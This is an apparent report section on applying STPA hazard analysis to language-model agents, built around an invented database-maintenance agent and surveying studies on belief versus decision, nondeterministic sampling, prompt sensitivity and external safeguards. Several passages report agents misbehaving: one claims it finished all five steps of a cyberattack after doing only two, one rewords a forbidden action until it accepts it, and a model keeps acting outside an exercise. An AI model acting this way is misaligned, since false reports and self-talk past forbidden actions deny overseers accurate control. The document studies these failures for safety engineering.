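All three assume a specification. The process model also depends on the rule, though less obviously, because Leveson and Thomas describe it as the beliefs that the control algorithm uses. The autobrake's false belief that the aircraft has stopped explains the missing brake command only because its rule is not to brake a stationary aircraft. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes whatever an engineer asks it to, regardless of which database it is connected to. A false belief about the connection would then not explain the deletion, and correcting that belief would not prevent it.

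Part of an agent's decision rule is written in the instructions in its context. An analyst can treat these instructions like a flight crew's operating procedures. In one of the Handbook's scenarios, the crew receives a fault indication but leaves the brake computer on because the procedures don't require switching it off. Similarly, if the maintenance agent's instructions don't require approval before a deletion, the specified rule is flawed. If they require approval and the agent deletes without it, the implementation is flawed. If the provider replaces the model with a version that interprets the same instructions differently, the rule has become inadequate over time.

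The list omits situations that the instructions don't cover, in which the agent falls back on whatever it learned in training. An agent that does varied work will often face such situations.

### Controllers whose rules nobody wrote

STPA's defenders can reply that it has always covered controllers of this kind. Nobody can write down a pilot's decision rule, yet Leveson and Thomas analyse people in the same way as other parts of a system. They note that a person's control algorithm is sometimes called decision-making, and that training, procedures and past experience may shape it. Thomas (2018) labels one diagram of the control loop as applying to both humans and computers. Barrett and colleagues, whose controllers are people, also include inadequate control algorithms among the causes they list.

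An engineer can often prevent the harm without knowing the controller's decision rule. Thomas's example is a car's gear lever that returns to the same position after every selection. The US road safety regulator found that the lever's poor feedback made drivers more likely to select a gear they didn't intend. The Audi A8 has a similar lever, but the car's software applies the parking brake if the driver gets out. This protects both a driver who forgot to select Park and one who wrongly believed they had selected it.

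STPA can cover people, but France (2017) wrote that it gave analysts little guidance on why people behave as they do. In *Engineering for Humans*, France and Thomas (2017) published an extension meant to help analysts understand why an unsafe action may seem appropriate to the person taking it. They demonstrated it on how pilots control an aircraft's pitch while recovering from a stall, using scenarios from the Air France 447 accident.

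*STPA Applied to Automotive Automated Parking Assist* (Green, Vernacchia and colleagues, 2016) shows the procedure in more detail. It divides the human controller into a part that updates the process model, the process model itself, and a part that devises control actions. In its example, while a car is parking itself, its computer doesn't react to an obstacle and the driver doesn't brake.

The analysts first look for false beliefs, such as a driver's belief that the parking system is on when it has switched itself off. They then ask how the belief arose, because a driver who didn't notice the change needs a different remedy from one who noticed but didn't understand it.

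Next, they suppose that the driver knows the system is on, that it hasn't reacted, and that an obstacle is in the way. They suggest three reasons why such a driver might still not brake. The driver may not know that the brake works while the system is on, may decide to switch the system off instead, or may still be waiting for it to act. To find reasons like these, analysts ask whether the controller knows it can take the action, what else it could do, and what other goals it has.

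None of these questions requires a written rule, so an analyst can ask them about the maintenance agent. Even if the agent knows that it is connected to production, it may not know that it can ask the database's owner for approval. It may plan to restore the records from a backup if anyone complains, or expect the database to refuse any deletion that isn't allowed.

The example also shows that belief and decision are hard to separate, even in people. A driver who doesn't know that the brake works has a false belief about the car. A driver who waits presumably expects the computer to act, which Green and colleagues elsewhere list as a process-model flaw. Only switching the system off instead of braking is clearly a decision. The more beliefs an analyst lists at the start, the fewer errors are left to attribute to the decision rule.

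*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of Sociotechnical Systems* (Harrington, 2025) adapts the extension, first made for operators, to managers and organisations, and adds scenario templates for analysts without training in human factors. Harrington describes a 2017 accident in a Tennessee hospital, where a nurse gave a patient vecuronium instead of the sedative Versed and the patient died. The nurse had years of training, and the medicine cabinet had been through a hazard analysis, but the conditions in which the nurse used it had not been examined as closely. The unit was badly understaffed, and the nurse was handling several urgent tasks in a department whose work was unfamiliar. These conditions explain much of the accident without a formula for the nurse's decisions.

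STPA works for human controllers because a great deal is known about people. An analyst can predict that a nurse who is interrupted and overworked will make more mistakes, even without knowing that particular nurse. *Extending the human controller methodology in systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* (2014) proposes a method for human controllers that "applies equally as well to an automated controller". This is true of a language-model agent only if analysts have comparable knowledge of how such agents go wrong.

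### Human errors and their counterparts in agents

In *Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents*, Bellay, Balint and colleagues (2025) try to apply that knowledge to agents. They take the "dirty dozen", a list of twelve common causes of human error, and propose a counterpart for each. The table gives six of the twelve, each with an invented example for the maintenance agent.

| Cause in people | Counterpart in an agent | Example |
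|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | The decision requires more context than the agent can process | After hours of queries, it loses track of the need for approval |
| Complacency | It relies too heavily on what it learned in training | It treats "test" records as disposable despite a note about trial customers |
| Distraction | Something in the context leads it to neglect a policy | It reads a long error log and then skips the check |
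| Pressure | It puts speed ahead of accuracy | It deletes the records without calling Identify |
| Stress | Conditions change faster than it can respond | The connection changes while it is planning |
| Norms | Norms from training conflict with the policy | It tidies up as a developer might on a private machine |

Some of these pairings agree with experiments. For example, models get worse as their context grows, and what they learned in training can interfere with what they read. The list is a much better checklist for the fourth step than "the control algorithm is inadequate".

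Bellay and colleagues' paper is a short proposal without experiments. A list that starts from human errors can also miss errors that only agents make. Bellay and colleagues describe some of these separately. A small change in the wording of an agent's input can produce a large change in its response. Because an agent takes in its own text, it may also correctly reject a forbidden action, reword the same action several times, and eventually accept one of the versions. People talk themselves into things too, but an agent can go through dozens of rewordings in minutes.

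Bellay and colleagues conclude that agents are vulnerable to many of the same causes of error as people but are often less stable and reliable. An analyst can reasonably expect two pilots with the same training to respond similarly to the same warning, and can interview them about it. The maintenance agent, however, may ask for approval when an engineer writes "remove" but not when the engineer writes "clear out". The use of STPA on human operators is therefore a good reason to apply its categories to an agent, but a weaker reason to trust an analyst's predictions of what the agent will do.

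Bellay and colleagues describe two ways to manage human error: blaming the individual and responding with more training, or assuming that mistakes will happen and changing the surrounding system. They recommend improving the model but also applying the second approach to agents, for example by limiting what an agent's tools accept and checking whether its output is reasonable.

### Earlier analyses of learned controllers

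In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) applied STPA to three systems that learned their rules from data: a statistical model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, an automatic insulin system for people with diabetes, and software that generates images for storyboards. They found that STPA's main concepts and steps apply to AI with some adaptation.

The insulin system is the closest to an agent. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software learns from rewards, so no engineer specifies the dose for each situation. Rismani and colleagues could still draw the learned program as a controller and name an unsafe event, such as the pump failing to release the required dose. They say the third step needed minimal modification, although whether an action was unsafe often depended on the social setting as well as on timing and order.

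In the fourth step, they added a kind of loss scenario in which the system's abilities change faster than its safeguards because of retraining, an update or a new use. The Handbook's third source of algorithm flaws could include this, but an analyst who thinks of gradual wear may not expect a provider to replace an agent's entire decision rule overnight.

Rismani and colleagues also changed where they drew the system's boundaries. Developers said they had little insight into what a model learns and little control over it, so a boundary around the model itself wasn't very useful. The researchers instead put boundaries around development and use, where people make decisions they can change. This is sensible, but their success is little evidence of whether STPA can explain a learned rule, since they mostly analysed the decisions around it. The lead author also carried out all three analyses,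 and none involved a language-model agent.

Negri, who leads a safety centre at Amazon Robotics, presented a related argument at an MIT workshop on STPA in March 2026. Negri (2026) points out in *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* that classical safety standards assume engineers fully specify behaviour during design, can list the possible faults, and validate the system once. Negri thinks none of these assumptions holds for large fleets of AI-driven robots, and recommends STPA for that reason.

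Negri's scenarios for warehouse robots include workers in yellow vests, who don't match the robot's training data, and a change in lighting that lowers its accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months without triggering an alarm. Negri treats both as process-model flaws. This is easy because the neural network recognises what is around the robot, while separate components plan its path and control its motion. The maintenance agent's network, by contrast, both interprets the tool results and chooses the action. Negri's analysis is therefore better evidence that STPA can handle learned perception than that it can handle learned decisions. The proposed safety system was still in development, and its first pilot had not been scheduled.

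### Tracing a learned rule back to its training

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) argue that these analyses usually stop too early. They surveyed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, and 29 modelled only how the system operates after deployment. In a learned system, the root cause of an error may be in the data, the training process or the network design, and an analyst who observes only the deployed system may never find it.

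The DeepSTPA method keeps the usual STPA steps but extends the control structure in two ways. It adds the development process, treating developers as controllers whose actions include preparing the training data or environment, choosing the training settings, and planning the tests. It also represents what the model's individual layers do.

Qi and colleagues demonstrate this on an emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning. With ordinary STPA, an analyst can identify that the system fails to provide the correct signal. DeepSTPA then helps the analyst trace that failure to possible causes, such as a reward that omits secondary goals or a layer that extracts too little information from its input.

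Suppose, as an illustration, that the company trains its maintenance agent on simulated databases. The agent earns 1 for finishing a job, and calling Identify first costs it a small amount $c$ in time. In a share $q$ of the training jobs, the connection leads to the wrong database, and deleting records there incurs a penalty $L$. An agent that identifies a wrong connection and reports it gets full credit for the job. The average rewards are then

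$$\text{delete without checking: } 1 - qL \qquad\qquad \text{check first: } 1 - c$$

Training favours checking only if $qL > c$. If the simulation never connects the agent to the wrong database, $q$ is zero, and training favours skipping the check however large the penalty is. An analyst who examines only the finished agent might record only that it deletes without checking, but one who also examines its development can find that the training jobs never gave it a reason to check, which an engineer can correct.

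The extension into the layers is harder to apply to language models. An engineer knows that a convolutional layer in an image network extracts features from a picture, but researchers have to discover by experiment what a language model's layers do. Some of DeepSTPA's layer-level entries also don't fit the definition of an unsafe control action. "The kernel size is too large" describes a design flaw without specifying a command or actual conditions, so in the Handbook's terms it is a possible cause and belongs in step four.

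In a qualitative comparison, Qi and colleagues rate the results of their own method, DeepSTPA, as comprehensive and those of ordinary STPA as partial, but they also rate DeepSTPA as harder and more expensive. Ordinary STPA can also include developers as controllers, as Hong and colleagues did with the data scientists who change a chatbot's model. DeepSTPA's main contribution is to make this a routine part of the analysis. The company that runs the maintenance agent may be unable to do this part, because a company that rents its model usually can't inspect the training. It can instead ask the provider what the training covered, or test for the habits that poor training would produce.

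### Hazards that nobody lists during design

Another criticism, which Harel (2026) makes in *STPD*, is that analysts can't foresee enough during design. The piece appeared in *A Decade of AI and Systems Engineering*, a 2026 magazine issue from the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE). Harel says STPA assumes that engineers can identify most hazardous scenarios, and the constraints that prevent them, at design time, and that this assumption fails when AI components change their behaviour and conditions keep shifting. Harel also objects that the number of possible system states grows exponentially, so nobody can examine them all. Just 20 yes-or-no variables give more than a million combinations.

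Harel proposes that engineers define how the system is meant to operate, and that the system continuously check whether it still matches that definition. If it doesn't, the system would start an emergency or recovery procedure. Harel accepts that this makes the analysis considerably more complex.

An analyst describing an unsafe control action only has to state the conditions that make it unsafe, so the objection about exponential growth is weaker than it looks. For example, "Deletes records marked 'test' while its connection leads to production" covers every combination of the other variables. But the analyst still has to think of the relevant variable, and Harel has a point about that.

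*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes an exercise in which two teams analysed an imaginary swarm of drones guarding a base, with an AI agent between the operator and the drones. The defending team used a version of STPA for security. The attacking team used a modified version of the same method and had incomplete knowledge of the design. The attackers still worked out the system's main responsibilities and unsafe control actions, and the two teams found the same losses and most of the same hazards. This supports the view that the first three steps of STPA don't require knowledge of the decision rule.

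The attackers devised 21 attacks, and the defenders had not anticipated 11 of them. One attack exploited the drones' rule of automatically leaving their planned route to investigate ambiguous signals. An attacker can create such signals in one place and enter at another. An analyst can easily name the unsafe action, failing to raise an alert about an intruder, without knowing this rule, but the defenders had no countermeasure to the attack. The exercise suggests that not knowing the decision rule mainly impairs step four, though one exercise can't establish a typical rate of missed attacks, and the teams couldn't settle every outcome without practical tests.

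### Separating a false belief from a bad decision

Step four asks the analyst to decide whether an unsafe action came from a false belief or a bad decision. In the autobrake, these are separate pieces of software. In a language model, one network produces the action from the context. An analyst can still write its behaviour as if it had two parts:

$$\pi(a \mid c) = \sum_b q(b \mid c)\, \delta(a \mid b)$$

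Here $q(b \mid c)$ is the probability that the agent forms belief $b$ from context $c$, and $\delta(a \mid b)$ is the probability that it then takes action $a$. Many different pairs of $q$ and $\delta$ give the same behaviour. Suppose the maintenance agent deletes production records in 30% of runs. It might mistake production for the test copy in exactly those runs, or it might know in every run that it is connected to production and delete anyway in 30% of them. The record of its actions would look the same, but better information would help only in the first case.

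Probes may distinguish the two if the analyst has access to the activations. Otherwise, the analyst can supply the true state and count how many unsafe deletions remain. In an illustrative test with invented numbers, the analyst saves the context from just before a deletion and connects the agent to a disposable database instead of the real one. The agent runs 200 times with the original context and 200 times with the true state added.

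| Version of the context | Deletions in 200 runs |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 |
| With an irrelevant fact of similar length | 58 |
| With an Identify result of "production" | 18 |
| With that result and a rule that allows deletion only on the test copy | 4 |
| With the same rule and an Identify result of "test" | 192 |

The irrelevant fact made almost no difference, so the drop from 60 to 18 wasn't simply an effect of adding text. Let $u_0$ be the number of unsafe deletions before the agent receives the true state and $u_1$ the number afterwards. The share that correct information removed is

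$$r = 1 - \frac{u_1}{u_0} = 1 - \frac{18}{60} = 70\%$$

For those deletions, the engineers should improve the agent's feedback. Adding the rule reduced the remaining 18 deletions to 4, so most of them came from a missing instruction. Preventing the last 4 requires a block outside the model. The final row confirms that the agent still does its job on the test copy. This check is needed because an agent that had stopped deleting anything would also score well in the row above.

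An analyst can't count all 18 deletions in the third row as bad decisions, because the agent may have misread the Identify result or failed to use it, leaving its belief false. Supplying correct information doesn't guarantee that the network adopts it as a belief.

Published experiments that supplied correct information in a similar way had very different results. The last column gives the calculated $r$ for three of them.

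| Experiment | Information supplied | Failures before | Failures after | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chattopadhayay and Halder, the tiger game | The calculated probability of each door | 8 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 75% |
| Pakhomov and colleagues, wrong values in a grid | A note with the right value | 49% | 34% | 31% |
| Huang and colleagues, Twenty Questions | The object and the correct rankings | 86.5% | 72.5% | 16% |

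The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison, and the counts in the first row are small. Still, the differences make sense given how much work remained after the models received the information. In the tiger game, they only had to choose whether to open a door. In the grid task they still had to get several other entries right, and in Twenty Questions they had to make up to 250 comparisons. Many of the remaining failures were probably slips in using the information, which an analyst could assign to interpretation or to the control algorithm.

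In Anthropic's experiments with Mythos 5, evidence that a target was real changed what the model wrote about it but not how often it acted outside the exercise. If what the model wrote reflected its belief, this is stronger evidence of a faulty decision.

An analyst can distinguish belief from decision even though a network may contain no real boundary between them. The analyst can sort errors by whether better information removes them, and choose the repair accordingly. The analyst has to repeat this sorting whenever the model changes, because a new version may use the same information differently.

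### What an agent's written reasoning can reveal

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and using that text seems like an easier solution. The maintenance agent might write, "I am connected to the test copy. The engineer asked for these records to be deleted, so I can delete them." The first sentence looks like its process model and the second like its control algorithm. An analyst can use these sentences only if they describe what led to the deletion.

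A model's written reasoning can influence its action, because everything the model writes becomes part of the input for the tokens that follow. In some tasks, such as Huang and colleagues' number shuffling, models do much better when they write out their steps.

Other results suggest that the connection can be weak. The agent that Okcu and colleagues studied had usually settled on a move well before its reasoning ended, so the rest of the text can't have determined the move. In *Contextual Drag*, models that recognised a draft as wrong were sometimes still influenced by it. An agent's report after acting can be even less reliable. Bellay and colleagues describe how an agent given a five-step cyberattack may succeed after carrying out only the first and last steps, but report that it completed all five.

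An analyst can test whether an agent's written reasoning affects its actions by editing that reasoning. Suppose the agent has written that it is connected to the test copy. The analyst changes only "test copy" to "production" and lets the agent continue from that point. If it deletes the records much less often, the sentence influenced its behavior. If it deletes them as often as before, it was probably relying on something else, though it may also have disregarded the edited sentence because it contradicts the rest of its context.

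This test can't detect an influence that the reasoning leaves out. To find one, the analyst has to change the situation. Suppose the agent deletes records in 60 of 200 runs when they are labeled "test", but in only 10 of 200 when the same records are labeled "pilot". If its reasoning in both versions mentions only the engineer's request, it omits the label, which strongly affects the decision. People also give sincere reasons that leave out what influenced them, so an operator's explanation deserves similar care. But the analyst can rerun an agent from the moment before its decision, which isn't possible with a human operator.

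The loss scenario should therefore rely on the reruns more than on the agent's explanation. An analyst who writes "The agent deleted the records because it thought the engineer had approved the deletion" may only be repeating what the agent wrote. Another analyst can check the claim that the agent is more likely to delete records with the label "test", even when Identify returns "production", and the engineers can change the label.

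## Whether STPA can handle a decision rule that varies at random

The maintenance agent may delete records in one run and ask for approval in the next, even when both runs start from the same saved context. An autobrake that receives the same inputs does the same thing every time. Agents vary because the serving software chooses their words partly by chance, rounding errors change with the load on the server, and small differences in wording can change the answer. An engineer can sometimes switch off the random word choice, and a provider can remove the rounding differences, but the agent may still treat "remove" and "clear out" differently.

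### Where the variation comes from

Sampling is deliberate. The network gives each possible next token a score $z_i$, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The lower the temperature $T$, the more strongly the software favours tokens with high scores. Suppose the agent is choosing between asking for approval and deleting, and asking scores 2 points higher. At a temperature of 1 it deletes 12% of the time, and at 0.5 it deletes 2% of the time. At zero, the software always picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding.

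Greedy decoding can make an agent perform worse. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (*On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, 2026) ran coding agents on 500 software problems, ten times for each setup. With one simple scaffold, the model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of the problems at its recommended temperature but 20.4% at temperature zero. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at both settings.

Greedy decoding also doesn't guarantee identical answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that a large Qwen3 model, given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

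The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. For example, a computer can evaluate $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ as 0 but $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ as 0.1. A provider's server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order of the additions. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such reversal. In one run "know" led "have" by 49.75% to 43.91%, and in another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

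One changed token can change the rest of a model's output. Yuan and colleagues ran a small reasoning model on competition mathematics with 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across these combinations, which fell to zero when they used more precise arithmetic. Since batch size can depend on how many other people are using the same provider, their number could affect whether the maintenance agent deletes a customer's records.

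Providers can remove this variation, but doing so slows the model. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, the rewritten operations took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 different outputs in 50 trials in normal mode and one in deterministic mode. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests a fix that needs less computation because it repeats only near-tied token choices at higher precision. This helped with small batches but not with batches of eight or more.

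Repeatable output would let an investigator replay an accident exactly, but it wouldn't make the agent safe. An agent that wrongly deletes records in a given context would then do so every time that context arose.

Sensitivity to wording would remain even if the model were perfectly repeatable. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, explain it with an approximate upper limit on how far a rewording can change the log-probability of the next token:

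$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \lVert \nabla_h \log \pi \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta h \rVert$$

The first factor on the right is how sensitive the output is to the activations $h$, and the second is the distance between the activations for the two wordings. An image classifier tends to move pictures of the same kind of object closer together as it processes them, but in the language models Liu and Chu tested, prompts with the same meaning moved apart, from a distance near 0 to about 70 in one model. When they forced the two sets of activations to match at a chosen layer, the sensitivity fell. The largest of these models had only 4 billion parameters. Also, a high limit allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one.

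Experiments on behaviour have produced conflicting results about how much wording matters. In *Read and Ignore* (2026), a Qwen model acting as an agent was given an original prompt and two rewordings that kept the meaning. It stated that it needed an instruction in 60% of runs with the original and in 0% and 100% with the rewordings, though each wording had only ten runs. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable shift in four models across 262 reworded questions, such as one comparing rain falling on an unframed watercolour with rain falling on a dog in a waterproof coat. That result concerns averages, however, so shifts in opposite directions may have cancelled out. Engineers can test the wording of an agent's instructions in advance, but they can't choose the words that users will type.

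### Why a worst-case method can tolerate randomness

STPA's defenders can reply that the definition of an unsafe control action doesn't refer to how often the action happens. Leveson and Thomas write that STPA is "not a best-case, average-case, or most-likely-case method". If the autobrake can brake during a normal take-off, the entry belongs on the list whether it would happen once in ten flights or once in ten million. Likewise, the maintenance agent's entry requires only that the agent can issue the delete command while it is connected to production. Sampling doesn't change the entry or the constraint that engineers derive from it.

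Methods older than STPA estimate how often each component fails and combine the results, which works only if failures are random events with a stable pattern. Leveson and Thomas leave probabilities out because, they say, software and people don't meet this condition. A human operator's decisions vary, as a language model's do, and STPA covers operators without a rate for each mistake.

A language model is an odd case, because its output really is a draw from a probability distribution. But that distribution applies to one context at a time. The overall chance of a deletion is

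$$P(\text{delete}) = \sum_c P(c)\,\pi(\text{delete} \mid c)$$

An analyst can estimate $\pi(\text{delete} \mid c)$ by rerunning the agent from a saved context $c$. The other factor, $P(c)$, is how often that context arises, which depends on what users ask, what the tools return and what the agent wrote earlier. Rerunning the agent from one context does not help estimate $P(c)$, so Leveson and Thomas's objection still applies to that factor.

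### What the worst case leaves undecided

The reply works for listing unsafe actions, but it doesn't help an engineer decide what to do with the list. An analyst can read the autobrake's code and rule out some explanations for a missing brake command. With sampling, nearly every token has some chance of being chosen next, so nearly any tool call can follow nearly any context. Some serving software drops the least likely tokens, but a rare harmful call can still occur.

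A decision rule that varies at random makes it harder to write useful loss scenarios in step four of STPA. "The model happened to sample an unlikely output" could explain every unsafe action on the list equally well, so it is no more useful as a loss scenario than "flawed process model".

It also makes the order of work harder to choose. Mylius suggests starting with the worst losses, and cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. But the maintenance agent might destroy production data by deleting records, by restoring an old backup over new data, or by copying test data in the wrong direction. These losses are about equally bad, so to decide which to prevent first, analysts need some idea of how likely each one is.

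Testing becomes less informative too. If the autobrake passes a test, it will pass the same test tomorrow. If the maintenance agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an unsafe deletion in each test, it will still pass a hundred tests in a row about 90% of the time.

### How small chances add up

Let $p$ be the chance of an unsafe action on each call, and suppose the calls are independent. The chance of at least one unsafe action in $n$ calls is

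$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.001$ and $n = 5{,}000$, the probability of at least one unsafe action is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or about 99.3%. An agent that makes 20 relevant calls a day would reach 5,000 calls in 250 days and take five unsafe actions on average in that time.

To bring the chance of any unsafe action in those 5,000 calls down to 1%, the engineers would need $p$ to be about 1 in 500,000. Showing this by testing is harder still, because after $m$ independent tests that resemble real work and produce no unsafe action, they can be 95% confident only that $p$ is below roughly $3/m$. They would need about 3,000 such tests to establish a rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 1.5 million for a rate below 1 in 500,000.

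### When a false belief links the calls

The formula assumes that errors are independent across calls, but calls that share a false belief tend to go wrong together. If a summary misidentifies the test copy and every later call in that session relies on it, the average error rate could still be 1 in 1,000, but the harm would be concentrated in sessions like that one. The table compares three invented cases in which the agent makes 5,000 calls in 50 sessions of 100.

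| How the errors arise | Chance of at least one unsafe action | Typical number if any occur |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, on 1 call in 1,000 | 99.3% | 5 |
| From a false summary in 1 session in 1,000, which affects every call in it | 4.9% | 100 |
| From a false line in a file that every session reads, with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the line is false | 0.1% | 5,000 |

The expected number of unsafe actions is five in every row. In the second and third cases, assuming independence overstates the chance that something goes wrong and greatly understates the damage if it does.

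Dependence between errors also weakens safeguards that rely on repetition. Suppose the scaffold queries the agent three times about whether to delete and proceeds only if all three answers are yes. If each answer had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong once in a billion times. If the errors come from a false summary that all three calls receive, the chance that all three are wrong stays at 1 in 1,000.

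Leveson and Thomas describe an aircraft incident that shows both problems. The manufacturer of a lithium-ion battery had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, yet two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system for removing smoke, but the battery malfunction shut down the unit that powered it, so the valves couldn't move to direct the smoke properly out of the aircraft.

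### What agents do when researchers repeat the task

Repeated tests of real agents show that errors cluster. With a different scaffold from the one mentioned earlier, DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of software problems on an average attempt. If every problem had the same independent chance of success, the agent would have solved 0.5% of them on all five attempts and 88% at least once. Bjarnason and colleagues found that it solved 15.5% on all five and 52.9% at least once. The agent could solve some problems nearly every time and others hardly ever. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) also warns that an agent's rate of repeated success often differs from the rate found by multiplying its single-run success rate by itself.

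This partly helps hazard analysis, because an average rate of 1 in 1,000 may come from a few kinds of context in which the agent nearly always deletes, and engineers can look for those and fix them. In Bjarnason and colleagues' tests, though, two runs of the same problem often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and went on to different solutions. Random sampling early in a run can also leave the agent with a false note that affects the rest of the run.

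Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models from three companies, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed it, which it doesn't for reasoning models. The tasks came from a general assistant benchmark and a simulated airline service desk. Their measure of consistent outcomes is

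$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} (2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the share of runs in which the agent completed task $t$, and $N$ is the number of tasks. A task that the agent completes every time scores 1, and one that it completes in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was modest in all the models, and two years of progress had improved overall reliability much less than accuracy. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they know more ways to do a task.

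A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, so an agent that always deleted the production database would be perfectly consistent but unsafe. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because an average would hide the catastrophes caused by an agent that behaves well the other 99% of the time. The newest models broke the airline's rules much less often than older ones, and serious violations were rare.

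They also found that the agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. This matters for STPA because a suitable command can be unsafe if it comes out of order. An agent that always makes a backup and always deletes the "test" records may delete the records first in some runs. A test that only checks whether both steps took place would not detect this.

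Newer models are more accurate, but they still don't answer consistently. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The researchers built the questions from ones that at least one strong model had got wrong, so the rates for ordinary questions should be better. Errors in visual perception also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the maintenance agent works with text. However, the questions involved no tools, and an agent's job has many more steps where it can make a mistake.

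Some failures vary from run to run, while others hardly vary. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at tasks that require a series of decisions. In one group of tasks, GLM-5.3-Flash got every decision right in at least one attempt for 54% of them, but in all three attempts for only 31%. On each task in another group, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all three attempts or failed in all three. Repeating a test exposes inconsistency like GLM-5.3-Flash's. When results are as consistent as GPT-6 Astra's, a single run is informative about that task, but an agent that fails it won't succeed by trying again.

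### Attaching failure rates to loss scenarios

One proposal is to keep STPA's list and add measured rates to it. *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA* (2025), a paper on electric aircraft that take off vertically, cites earlier combinations of STPA with three numerical methods. Failure mode and effects analysis examines components one at a time, a fault tree traces the combinations of events that lead to an accident, and a Bayesian network represents how the probability of one event depends on others. A Bayesian network suits an agent best, because one false summary can raise the probability of many later actions.

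Suppose the scaffold opens the wrong connection in 1 job in 500. The analyst reruns the agent from a typical context of this kind, and it deletes production records in 60 of 200 runs. The estimated rate is

$$\frac{1}{500} \times \frac{60}{200} = 0.0006$$

or six unsafe deletions in 10,000 jobs. The second fraction is fairly solid, since 60 out of 200 implies a true rate of roughly 24% to 36% for that context. The first may be a guess, and if the wrong connection really occurs in 1 job in 50, the result is ten times higher. The analyst also has to measure the second fraction again whenever the model changes.

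An estimated rate is good enough for deciding what to fix first, but it is a poor reason to remove an entry from the list, especially if nobody has observed the unsafe action. After 200 runs without a deletion, the true rate in that context could still be as high as 1.5%. An attacker who learns which wording triggers a deletion can also make a rare context occur often.

Analysts can do much of the sorting without precise rates. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) divides tasks into those that an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. A hazard analyst could divide unsafe actions in the same way. An action that occurs in every run from a given context probably has a specific cause, such as a false line in the summary or a missing rule. An action that occurs in only some runs suggests that the agent is close to undecided, and a clearer instruction may settle its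 choice. An action that occurs in no run still needs a safeguard if the loss would be severe.

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which prevents anyone from choosing a threshold the agent has already met. It also recommends counting both the prohibited actions the agent attempted and those a safeguard blocked. If the maintenance agent attempts 50 production deletions and a monitor blocks them all, no customer loses data, but the company learns how much it depends on the monitor.

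### Limits that hold whichever output the model produces

For the worst losses, a fixed limit outside the model is more useful than a measured rate. If the delete command itself checks the database's number and rejects production databases, a production deletion fails whether the agent attempts it once in 1,000 calls or once in three. Sampling, server load and wording then don't affect that hazard, and the analysts can examine the check as they would any other software. They still need measured rates for actions that no fixed rule can judge, such as sending a customer an email that may be misleading.

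Zafar, Carella and Mata (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Large Language Models on Safety-Critical Processes*, used STPA to study engineers who rely on language models. They propose human oversight, validation practices and training to address the models' unpredictability, and say that these measures still need testing in real conditions. Oversight is hardest when errors are rare. If 1 in 1,000 of the maintenance agent's deletion requests is wrong, the person approving them has to notice it among about 999 correct ones.

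An imperfect check can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the agent's. A reviewer who misses 1 in 100 wrong deletions would reduce the chance that at least one wrong deletion gets through in 5,000 calls from 99.3% to 4.9%. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary, or a second language model that receives the same summary, provides little of this benefit.
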